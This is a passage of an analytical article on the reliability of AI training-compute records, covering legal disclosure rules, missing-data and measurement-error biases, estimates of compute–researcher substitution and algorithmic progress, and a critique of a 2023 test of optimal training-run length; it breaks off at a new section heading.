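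The total number of chips at Google and Meta is fairly well known, but the share used by each company's AI laboratory is uncertain. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% of the total, and said this involved significant guesswork. Meta uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI put its AI laboratory's share between 33% and 80%. The intervals for DeepMind and OpenAI overlap too much to determine which had more chips.

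Even a perfect count of a company's chips would not show how the company uses them. A company divides its chips between serving customers, running experiments and doing final training runs, and it can change that division from week to week. Some of the chips that run OpenAI's models belong to Microsoft's own services, and OpenAI may be unable to move them to research. Epoch AI estimates that decisions about such chips could change a developer's total by 10 to 25%.

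Suppose a company keeps 1.74 million H100 equivalents for a year and uses half for R&D, as OpenAI did with its compute spending in 2025. Suppose also that 10% of the R&D chips' time goes to final runs, about OpenAI's share of spending in 2024. That is 87,000 chips working all year, or 760 million chip-hours, which would produce about 8 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision and a utilisation of 0.3. The company could have used it all on one model, or trained eight models with 10^26 FLOP each. A single run could have used 87,000 chips for 12 months or 350,000 for three. All of these plans were feasible with that number of chips, so the chip count can't show which one the company chose.

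### What the law requires developers to record

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these sources that directly requires a record of run length. It requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including training compute and training time, and to give it on request to the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

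The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, includes a standard documentation form. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must keep the records either way. The form asks the provider to describe which period it measured, give its length in calendar days and in hardware-days (such as days of work by one A100), and explain how it measured or estimated the compute. Consistent answers would remove much of the confusion between elapsed time and computing time in Epoch AI's records. A coarser version of the duration question offers four ranges, and the range from one to three months is wide enough to hide most of the differences between frontier runs.

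California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes the developer makes. These developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Developers do not have to disclose the training compute or training time in any of these documents.

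| Record | Training compute or time | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Both | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU notice that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP | Evidence that the model met the threshold | European Commission, which must publish a list of systemic-risk models |
| EU summary of training content | Neither, only the data used | The public |
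| California release report | Neither | The public |
| California summary of risks from internal use of models | Neither required | State emergency services office |

The public therefore gets at most a yes-or-no answer about a threshold. A model on the Commission's list will generally have used more than 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold, so a listing doesn't prove that a model exceeded it. Inferring compute from a California report is riskier, because developers can publish similar reports for smaller models. SB 53 doesn't treat the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP as frontier models, though it covers Anthropic once the company begins training a larger one.

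The legal records also depend on the developer's own calculation. A regulator that receives a figure of 9 × 10^25 FLOP could check it with the hardware method if it also had the chip type and the hardware-days. The EU form provides some of this information. An outside researcher would have to trust the regulator, much as readers of METR's report have to trust METR.

The US federal government came close to collecting its own records. President Biden's 2023 executive order told companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed a rule requiring regular reports. METR submitted comments on the proposal that October, according to its *Updates*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Bureau had finalized the rule. ETV Bharat reports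 that his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

Congress could still demand the records. After METR published its findings, thezvi backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and recommended requesting the uncut report and anything else the company knows about its rate of progress. A subpoena would get around both company secrecy and employees' confidentiality agreements, but a committee that obtained the figures might also keep them confidential.

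## How gaps and errors distort conclusions

Regulators and companies don't publish the best records, so researchers draw conclusions from public figures that are incomplete and partly wrong. Some of these faults only make a result less precise. Others bias it in one direction, and adding more models of the same kind doesn't remove that bias.

### Three kinds of missing data

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by what determines which values are missing. Values are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to any property of the things recorded. If a faulty storage system wiped the logs of every tenth training run, the remaining logs would still be a fair sample, so researchers could ignore the gaps and lose only some precision.

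Values are "missing at random", a confusing name, if the gaps depend on facts that researchers have on record but not on the missing values. Suppose one conference asks authors for their run lengths and 60 of its 100 papers report them, while another doesn't ask and 20 of its 100 papers do. Runs average ten days at the first conference and four at the second, and within each conference long runs are as likely to be reported as short ones. The 80 reported runs average 8.5 days, but the true average is seven. Researchers can recover the true average by giving the two conferences equal weight, because they know where each paper appeared.

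Values are missing not at random if, even after researchers account for all the recorded data, whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. Training compute at the leading companies is the main example. Suppose leading developers release ten models in a year, and the six with a compute figure all used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the other four were similar, the average for all ten is also about 3 × 10^25. If their developers withheld the figures because the models used ten times as much, the average on a logarithmic scale is about 7.5 × 10^25, and the largest runs used about 3 × 10^26. The six known figures are the same in both cases, so no statistical test on them can show which case is true.

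To account for models with undisclosed compute, researchers need information from outside the data, such as a limit stated by the developer, or an assumption about how these models differ from others. For example, imputing compute from benchmark scores assumes that developers who withhold compute figures are about as efficient as those who publish them. The worst-case limits used for surveys help less, because compute has no fixed maximum.

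All three kinds of missing data probably occur in training records. Academic teams lose logs more or less by accident, some conferences ask for hardware details and others don't, and companies hide their largest runs. These gaps also affect any study that needs known run lengths, including the 2023 test of run-length theory on 95 past runs.

### Random errors in compute

Recorded compute figures can be wrong, and the confidence labels in Epoch AI's *Estimation* guidelines show roughly how wrong. Each label is a 90% interval, which can be converted into a standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of an error. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, one unit is a factor of ten in compute. If errors on that scale follow a bell curve, 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations of zero. A Confident label means within a factor of three, or 0.48 units, so it implies a standard deviation of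 0.48 ÷ 1.645 = 0.29. The same calculation gives 0.61 for Likely entries and 0.91 for Speculative ones.

These errors do limited harm when compute is the outcome being explained, as in a plot of compute against release date. Overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel, so the estimated growth rate is right on average but less certain. Suppose models scatter around the true trend with a standard deviation of 0.5. Likely errors, with a standard deviation of 0.61, would raise the scatter to 0.79, the square root of 0.5² + 0.61². The uncertainty interval for the growth rate would be about 1.6 times as wide, and researchers would need about 2.5 times as many models to make up for it.

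Errors in recorded compute widen the interval around an estimated growth rate. Published intervals already include this effect because researchers fit their trends to the recorded figures, which contain the errors. The effect is most visible over short periods. In an analysis with data to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the 27 months after February 2022, it estimated 4.4-fold growth a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

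Random errors are more harmful when compute is the explanatory variable, as in a plot of model capability against compute. A model with an ordinary amount of compute and an overestimated record appears too far to the right, with only ordinary capability. An underestimated model appears too far to the left. The errors stretch the cloud of points sideways, and the fitted line becomes flatter than it should be. The fraction of the true slope that survives, on average, is:

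var(x) ÷ (var(x) + var(error))

Here var(x) is the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the models' true compute on the logarithmic scale, and var(error) is the variance of the errors. The table applies the formula to three illustrative standard deviations of true compute. Four models spaced evenly over a tenfold range have a standard deviation of about 0.4, and one of 3 would require models from several decades.

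| Label | Standard deviation of error | Slope surviving, spread 0.4 | Spread 1 | Spread 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 66% | 92% | 99% |
| Likely | 0.61 | 30% | 73% | 96% |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 16% | 55% | 92% |

The same database can be accurate enough for one study but not for another. Errors typical of records rated "Likely" barely affect a comparison across the whole history of AI, but they hide most of the relationship among models of similar size. They can also make the sample look more varied than it is, with a true spread of 0.4 appearing as 0.73.

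Researchers who know the size of the errors can correct for them by dividing the measured slope by the fraction of the true slope that remains after the errors weaken it. This works only if the errors are unrelated to the models' true compute and to the outcome. Compute figures imputed from benchmark scores don't meet that condition in any study of capability.

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* is a typical case. It plots METR's measure of task length, the time people need for tasks that a model completes half the time, against Epoch AI's compute estimates. The slope on logarithmic scales is 0.694, so ten times the compute goes with about five times the task length. If the models had a spread of 1 and all the entries had Likely errors, the true slope would be 0.95, or about nine times the task length. With the same spread and Confident errors, the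 task length would be less than six times as long.

Another distortion biases the slope in the opposite direction. Training methods improved while compute grew, so the slope of a line fitted to these points includes some of the gains from better methods. Correcting only for errors in compute could make the estimate worse.

### Errors that grow over time

Like mixed definitions of run length, overestimates of compute distort a growth rate only if they change over time. Suppose estimates are accurate in the first year, and after five years of steadily growing error they are three times too high. The errors alone then add growth of 3^(1/5) = 1.25-fold a year. If measured growth is fivefold a year, true growth is:

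5 ÷ 1.25 = 4-fold a year

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Over five years, fivefold growth multiplies compute by 3,125 and fourfold growth by 1,024. A forecaster starting from a run of 10^26 FLOP would expect a 10^28 FLOP run after 2.9 years at the fivefold rate and 3.3 years at the fourfold rate.

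Epoch AI's intervals can't reveal a growing overestimate, because the randomly redrawn samples behind them all contain it.

The errors may well have grown in recent years, as companies disclosed less and outsiders had to guess more. The known errors for Claude models released in 2026 are overestimates, which would inflate measured growth. The underestimate of GPT-4.5, if it is one, would lower measured growth, and so would secrecy. If the largest run on record after five years were a third the size of the largest real one, measured growth of fourfold a year would correspond to actual growth of about fivefold. The two biases could cancel out, but whether they do can't be determined from public figures.

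### Choosing the largest models

Researchers who study the frontier usually pick the five or ten models with the highest estimated compute at each date, which favours models whose compute is overestimated. If the true compute of all models in a period has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the estimates have errors typical of the "Likely" confidence rating, a model recorded at 100 times the average is overestimated by a factor of 3.5 on average. With errors typical of the "Confident" rating, the factor is 1.4.

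This makes the frontier look larger than it is, but it distorts the growth rate only if the quality of the records changes over time. If frontier entries went from Confident to Likely over five years, the selection would inflate measured growth by a factor of about 1.2 a year, so a measured fivefold annual growth would really be 4.2-fold. This example is also illustrative, because nobody has published the confidence labels of frontier models year by year.

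The number of top models included has little effect on estimated compute growth. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 and got growth of 5.15- to 5.44-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. In a later analysis of models since 2018, Epoch AI compared the top 5, 10 and 15 and found no statistically significant differences in the growth of compute, chip speed, number of chips or training time. Each analysis changed only the number of models and kept the same compute estimates, so neither can detect errors in those estimates.

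Other choices about which models to include matter much more.

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Top 10 at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Epoch AI's older definition of the frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7-fold | 3.4 to 4.0 |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo systems | About 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 3.6 to 4.9 |
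| Top 10, with them | About 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3-fold | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 2.5 to 10.2 |
| OpenAI's five main GPT models | Not stated | 10.9-fold | 4.0 to 62.6 |

The older definition counted a model as frontier if its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models released around the same time. Epoch AI prefers the top 10 because it is less sensitive to unusual models. But the two definitions give 5.3-fold and 3.7-fold growth from the same database, and the intervals around these estimates don't overlap.

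The Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used enormous amounts of compute for 2017, mostly to generate games to learn from. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Growth of 4.2-fold a year compounds to 1,300-fold over five years, compared with 390-fold for growth of 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI reasonably excluded the pair as poor examples of modern machine learning, but this decision about two entries affects the result as much as a threefold error in the newest models would.

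Epoch AI also checked what forecasters could have predicted in June 2020 from data on earlier models. Training compute had been growing 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP at those rates gives 7.8 × 10^24 and 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is between the two forecasts and within a factor of four of each. The forecasts differ from each other by a factor of almost nine.

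Studies that need more data than a compute estimate have smaller samples. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) started with 276 models that had a compute estimate and were published between October 2015 and the end of 2023. It kept the 45 that had been in the top 10 at release and compared the result with those from three other selection methods. It excluded models without a compute estimate from the start, so the comparison does not test how their absence affected the result.

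Selection also affects counts of models above a legal threshold. Epoch AI warns that its projections probably undercount these models as the frontier moves further past a threshold, because smaller models are less likely to be notable or publicly documented. A regulator that used the projections to plan its workload would probably hire too few people.

### Can compute replace researchers?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used Epoch AI's compute figures to address the disputed question of whether AI systems that take over AI research could improve themselves faster and faster without more chips. This "software-only intelligence explosion" could stall if research also needs compute for experiments, because a huge number of automated researchers would then be waiting for a fixed number of chips.

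Whether an intelligence explosion is possible depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, written σ. When staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per employee by σ%. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers can largely replace each other. If it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

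Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from this equation:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, but the periods they list for the four companies add up to 25 years. The equation gives each company its own constant, so σ is estimated from changes within companies.

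One study had to construct most of its inputs. It took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Where financial statements were missing, it estimated wages from job postings and salary websites. For training compute, it added up Epoch AI's figures for each company's models in a year, and repeated the previous year's figure when a company had no major release. It assumed research compute was a third of training compute for every company and year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

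The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, was 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. A second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the newest models, which become more expensive as models grow, so it adds the logarithm of training compute to the right-hand side of the regression. This gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

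| Version | σ, research compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The results are qualitatively similar across all these checks in the second column but not in the first, although Whitfill and Wu describe both that way. In the first column, calculating compute prices differently moves σ from well above 1 to 0.89, and the answer depends on whether σ is above or below 1. The 0.89 has a standard error of 0.10, so it can't be distinguished from 1. Neither can the estimate from 2020 onwards, which has a standard error of 0.67.

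Assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute is a bigger problem for the second version, because it implies that every company could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out of the outcome. The estimate of σ therefore depends only on how staff numbers moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute, and not on research compute.

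The ratio is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of its R&D compute as on final training runs, while Whitfill and Wu assume a third as much. The two sources probably define "training" differently. In the first version, a ratio that is wrong by the same factor every year doesn't affect the estimate of σ, since the constant absorbs the error. But if the ratio rose over the decade, the estimate would be biased, because wages were rising relative to compute prices at the same time.

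A growing overestimate of training compute would also inflate σ. Suppose the ratio of wages to compute prices rose 50% a year, an illustrative figure, and the overestimate reached a factor of three after five years. This false growth would add about 0.54 to σ. Removing it would leave the main estimate at about 2.0 but lower the estimate from 2020 onwards from 1.49 to 0.95.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge most of this. They say that it isn't obvious which version is right, that the data are unreliable and cover only four companies, and that most of the variation comes from companies scaling up over time. They planned randomised trials to measure σ directly. Epoch AI, introducing a November 2025 article on its *AI software progress* page, likewise argues that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise and needs experiments.

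*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to research labour and could hold back AI progress. Only one of the two versions of their estimate supports this, the one where research compute drops out of the equation. But the 2026 paper does not build on the estimate, because its own model leaves out such bottlenecks.

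### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected data on more than 400 language models tested on three standard text datasets. They could use about 60% of the models, because the analysis needed each one's test result, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. They estimated that the compute required for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), a 2.7-fold gain per year (1.8 to 6.3).

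Conclusions drawn from these records call for caution because data were sparse before 2017 and some papers left out facts such as the number of parameters. Developers also tended to introduce better algorithms and larger models at the same time, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart.

For the 2025 estimate of sixfold a year, Ho and colleagues put 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that:

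capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, where Meta used the same methods throughout. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. The analysis excludes distilled models, which learn from another model's output.

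An error in k has a large effect because it appears in an exponent.

| Family used to find k | k | Gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues don't know why the Llama 3.1 value is so low. They trust it less than the others but had no strong reason to exclude it. Random errors in compute probably aren't the cause, though they would lower k, especially in a family of models with a small spread of compute. Meta's models within a family share most of their errors, such as a wrong count of the training text, and multiplying every model's compute by the same factor doesn't change the slope. Estimating k within families therefore protects well against bad compute data, but with four models in each family, k remains very uncertain.

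In the equation, a given yearly rise in capability fixes the product of compute growth and efficiency growth, so overestimating the compute of recent frontier training runs makes algorithms look less important than they are. If recorded compute grew fivefold a year but true compute grew only fourfold, a measured sixfold efficiency gain would really be 7.5-fold. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also thinks compute is a poorer guide to the pace of the frontier than outsiders expected.

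Ho and colleagues also calculated the gain among the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, and got ninefold a year, with estimates from 3 to 40. This selection favours models whose recorded compute is too low, because a capable model with little recorded compute appears to have unusually efficient algorithms. The bias would inflate the growth rate only if underestimates had become larger or more common over time.

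*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that estimates of progress based on a 2020 study of image recognition could vary about tenfold, depending on whether researchers measured the compute needed to reach an easy level of accuracy or a difficult one. When the level is easy, even early models can reach it with a little more compute, so later algorithms seem to have saved less.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether these studies measure new ideas at all. Some algorithms may save more compute the larger the model is, so developers would get more efficient just by scaling up. To compare this explanation with earlier estimates, the paper converts years into compute with Epoch AI's growth rate of 4.1-fold a year. Measured efficiency grew 2.83-fold a year over the same period, so each tenfold increase in compute went with a 5.5-fold gain in efficiency.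 Better compute records would make those numbers more accurate, but researchers still couldn't separate the two explanations while compute and time rise together. To do that, they would need to train old and new algorithms at several model sizes and compare them directly.

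## A worked case: do researchers choose run lengths to get the most compute per dollar?

A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start training now on today's chips, or wait, buy better ones and train for less time. Epoch AI published a theory of that choice in 2022. In 2023, a student from the Harvard AI Safety Team, mentored by Epoch AI staff, tested the theory by checking it against Epoch AI's records and emailing researchers.

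### The best length in theory

The idea is older than large AI models. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999), a light-hearted paper by astronomers, works out when a long calculation would finish sooner if it started later. If computers of a given price double in speed every 18 months, a calculation that would take less than 26 months should start at once. For a longer one, it is best to wait until new computers could do it in 26 months. A job that would take 41.2 months on a current machine finishes 3.25 months sooner if the researchers wait a year and then use a new one.

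Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, fixed the deadline instead of the amount of work. Their developer has a set budget, spends all of it on chips on one day, and trains until the deadline:

compute per dollar = (T − S) × H(S)

T is the deadline, S is the day the developer buys the chips and starts training, and H(S) is the quality of the chips on sale that day, in FLOP/s per dollar. H grows exponentially at a yearly rate g. Starting later raises H(S) but shortens T − S, and the product peaks where its derivative with respect to S is zero:

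H(S) × [g × (T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g

Epoch AI had estimated g at 0.281, meaning that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much speed each year. The best run length is then about 3.55 years, or 42.6 months. It depends only on g, not on the budget or how good today's chips are. With g at 0.281, speed per dollar improves by about 2.4% a month. A developer with 60 months left loses 1.7% of its training time by waiting a month, so it should wait. With 24 months left it loses 4.2%, so it should already have started.

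Waiting is more worthwhile if training methods are also improving and budgets are growing. The growth rates then add up, which makes the best run shorter. The student recalculated two of the four limits with a newer estimate of algorithmic progress.

| What improves while the developer waits | Combined yearly rate in 2022 | Epoch AI's limit | Limit in the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 42.6 months | 42.6 months |
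| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 14.6 months | 9.96 months |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.12 months | 9.12 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | 1.85 | 6.5 months | 5.4 months |

Sevilla and colleagues took their rate of algorithmic progress from a 2020 study of image recognition, which implies a 1.7-fold gain a year. The limits in the 2023 test imply a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Neither figure comes from the records of run lengths, so all the uncertainty about algorithmic progress carries over to the theory.

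An error in one input had an even larger effect. In the last scenario, the first version of *The longest training run* used 3.84 instead of 1.03 for the growth rate of budgets, and got a limit of 2.52 months. Epoch AI corrected the calculation on its website in June 2023, but the forum copy still has the old number. The introduction on Epoch AI's page also still gives "less than 3 months" for developers who can't upgrade their chips, while the table gives 6.5 months.

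Developers can also add new chips to a run after it starts. Growing budgets are then no reason to wait, because later money can still buy chips for the same run, and the limit returns to 3.6 years if algorithms stay fixed. In May 2026, Epoch AI added a case in which algorithms also improve but the developer commits to one training recipe at the start, which gives a limit of 10.2 months.

The formula also shows how much compute per dollar a developer loses by choosing a different run length. A run of length L gets a fraction gL × e^(1 − gL) of the best possible compute per dollar. For a three-month run, that fraction is 18% if only chips improve, and 79% if budgets and algorithms also improve at the 2022 rates. In the second case, the developer loses only about a fifth of its compute, so even one that cared a lot about value for money might well choose three months over the optimal six and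 a half if it were in a hurry.

Sevilla and colleagues argue that competition favors runs near the best length, without claiming that developers calculate that length. Many labs start runs at different times, and the lab whose run is closest to the best length will release the largest model, whether or not it planned to. The paper presents the result as a limit on the length of impressive models' training runs, which is a weaker claim than that researchers aim for 1/g.

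### How the 2023 test prepared the records

The student began *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* with 746 training runs from several Epoch AI datasets. Only 95 were usable, about one in eight. Most of the others had no run length, and for a few the student couldn't find which chip was used.

The remaining entries needed new figures for both cost and compute. Epoch AI's datasets counted only part of the chips' price towards each run, assuming that the developer would use or rent out the chips afterwards. The theory uses the full price, so the student looked up the price of each type of chip and multiplied it by the number of chips. Customers rent Google's TPUs instead of buying them, so there was no price to look up, and runs on TPUs appear in the comparisons of run length but not of cost. Google trains its own largest models on TPUs and is one of two companies that Sevilla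 and colleagues name as typical buyers of hardware. The cost comparisons therefore leave out some of the developers the theory fits best.

The student recalculated compute with the hardware method, assuming 0.3 utilisation for every run. The new figures sometimes disagreed with the old ones, though usually by less than a factor of ten. For NVIDIA's V100, the student used a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, while Epoch AI's online calculator listed 15 trillion. The higher number is the chip's speed with tensor cores, and the lower one is roughly its speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The higher number is reasonable for a large company's run, but it overstates compute about eightfold for a small project that never switched the tensor cores on. V100s and A100s together made up the majority of the chips in the dataset.

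### What one long run can refute

The longest run in the student's dataset, almost certainly OpenAI Five, dated from 2019 and lasted 4,320 hours (180 days, or about six months). It was longer than the 5.4-month limit but shorter than the other three, so the student concluded that the data had falsified the strictest limit and were consistent with the rest.

That is the right form of argument, because one reliable counterexample can refute an upper limit. But the result depends on how the run's length is measured. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days spread over 296, and the theory concerns the time from a run's start to its finish, during which better chips and methods appear whether or not the old chips are working. Measured that way, the run lasted 9.7 months and also exceeded the 9.12-month limit.

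Only three of the 185 notable models in Epoch AI's published list of training times took longer than 5.4 months to train. They are OpenAI Five; DreamerV3, a game-playing system that took 272 days; and Falcon-180B, a language model from Abu Dhabi that took 180 days.

The 272-day training time recorded for DreamerV3 is unreliable. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained each agent on a single A100, and their Minecraft agent took nine days. They trained separate agents for more than 150 tasks, so 272 days may be a total over many of them. The compute entry, 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, is only 3% of what one A100 could do at full speed in 272 days, and 91% of what it could do in nine. Neither is a normal utilisation, so the time and compute entries probably describe different things.

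| Limit | In days | Longer runs in the list as recorded | With OpenAI Five at 180 days and DreamerV3 at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 months | 164 | 3 | 2 |
| 6.5 months | 198 | 2 | 0 |
| 9.12 months | 278 | 1 | 0 |
| 9.96 months | 303 | 0 | 0 |

Whether any recorded run exceeds Epoch AI's 6.5-month limit therefore depends on two entries. If both take their shorter values, no run exceeds that limit, but two exceed the student's 5.4-month limit. One of those two is Falcon-180B, whose recorded 180 days may be a rounded "six months".

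OpenAI Five is also an imperfect counterexample because it breaks several of the theory's assumptions. OpenAI ran it on Google's cloud, and Sevilla and colleagues don't expect the theory to apply to most rented hardware. The team also changed the training method and the number of chips during the run. The theory's central mechanism did operate, though, because Rerun, which started later with the final design, beat the original with far less compute. But as a commenter on the forum version of the theory pointed out, the team learned that design from the long run, so it couldn't have waited and started with it.

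The lack of a counterexample is much weaker evidence. The student suggested that six months might be a soft limit until 2030, since no run in the dataset had lasted longer. But if one run in every hundred lasted longer than six months, a random sample of 95 would contain no such runs 38% of the time. The 95 runs were also not a random sample, because long runs at secretive companies were the least likely to have a recorded length.

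The student also plotted the longest run of each year against time and extrapolated to 4,758 hours (6.6 months) for 2030. As the student acknowledged, the dataset had far more runs from 2019 to 2022 than from 2013 to 2018, and the longest run in a larger sample tends to be longer even if run lengths in general have not changed. For example, Epoch AI's updated list now has a longest run of 296 days for the year in which the student's longest was 180 days.

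### The correlation between run length and compute per dollar

The student found a strong correlation between how long a run lasted and its compute per dollar. For runs of more than 100 hours, R² was 0.85, meaning run length accounted for 85% of the variation in compute per dollar. For runs of more than 10^20 FLOP, it was 0.86. The student reasoned that if researchers had already chosen the run length that gave the most compute per dollar, longer runs wouldn't consistently get more per dollar than shorter ones.

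The correlation comes from the definition. The student calculated compute per dollar as run length multiplied by hardware quality, so on a logarithmic scale:

log(compute per dollar) = log(run length) + log(hardware quality)

One of the two quantities being compared includes the other as a term. If run length and hardware quality are unrelated, R² is the variance of log run length divided by the sum of the variances of log run length and log hardware quality. Suppose the standard deviation on a base-10 log scale is 0.8 for run length, which is typical of runs that range from hours to months, and 0.34 for hardware quality, which is a factor of 2.2. R² is then 0.85, even if researchers chose their run lengths at random.

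The correlation between run length and compute per dollar also depends on charging each run the full price of its chips. If an A100 costs $10,000 and runs at a utilisation of 0.3, a 10-day run gets 8 × 10^15 FLOP per dollar and a 100-day run gets ten times as much. If the developer instead rents the same chips at $2 per chip-hour, both runs get 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar and the correlation disappears. The student conceded that a strong correlation was "not really surprising", but still counted it as evidence against the theory.

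The run lengths are better evidence. Most recorded runs lasted days or weeks, and nobody who bought chips for a single run and wanted the most compute for the money would stop after a week. Either researchers don't maximise compute per dollar, or they don't pay the full price of the chips for each run. The second is true of anyone who keeps the chips, as the student noted. Under the theory, a developer who can rent any number of chips should wait until the last moment and use an enormous number of them very briefly. In practice, the number of chips available and the difficulty of splitting the work among them prevent this.

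A further prediction was that, among runs from the same year, longer ones should have worse chips, because their developers must have bought them earlier. The student found no such relationship in any year except 2016, which had four data points. The test had almost no chance of finding one, even if the theory is right. A 30-day run has to start 27 days earlier than a three-day run that ends at the same time, and chips improve by only about 2% in 27 days. With a fixed utilisation, hardware quality also depends only on the type of chip, so most runs in the dataset would have had one of a few values, too far apart to show a 2% difference.

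The student's objection that chips improve in jumps is more serious. NVIDIA and its competitors release new generations every year or two, so a developer that delays a three-month run by a few weeks will usually buy the same chip. Before anyone had tested the theory, Sevilla and colleagues had argued in a footnote that jumps would shift the best run length by a few months at most. A shift of that size matters a great deal if the limit is 6.5 months, but little if it is 42.6 months.

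### Old chips and who reports them

The chips in the dataset were 2.54 years out of date on average, which the student equated with paying about twice as much for each operation. This lag is the most direct evidence against the assumption that developers buy the best hardware available when they start.

Epoch AI's database has publication dates but no start dates. If the student used publication dates, the 2.54-year age includes the training itself and the months spent writing up the results.

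The average also depends on who reports their hardware. Universities have older chips than leading companies and publish the details more often. The academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed in April 2024 mostly had RTX 3090s, A6000s and A100s, all of which NVIDIA introduced in 2020. If 80% of the recorded runs used three-year-old chips and the other 20%, from rich companies, used chips about eight months old, the average would be 2.54 years, even though the companies were behaving as the theory assumes.

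The student checked for this by looking at large runs separately and found that their chips were even older, at three years. A run counted as large if it used at least 10^20 FLOP, which a single A100 at 30% utilisation reaches in 12 days. We can therefore learn little from this subset about companies with thousands of chips.

But reporting probably doesn't explain everything. Meta trained Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, on A100s, and the Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3, released in 2025, on H100s from 2022. Both had a lot more money than a university department. Using old chips can also be sensible, since the owner has already paid for them and another run costs little beyond electricity and the value of other work the chips could have run. The chip ages are good evidence that ordinary researchers don't wait for new hardware, but only suggestive evidence about the largest developers.

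### What researchers said

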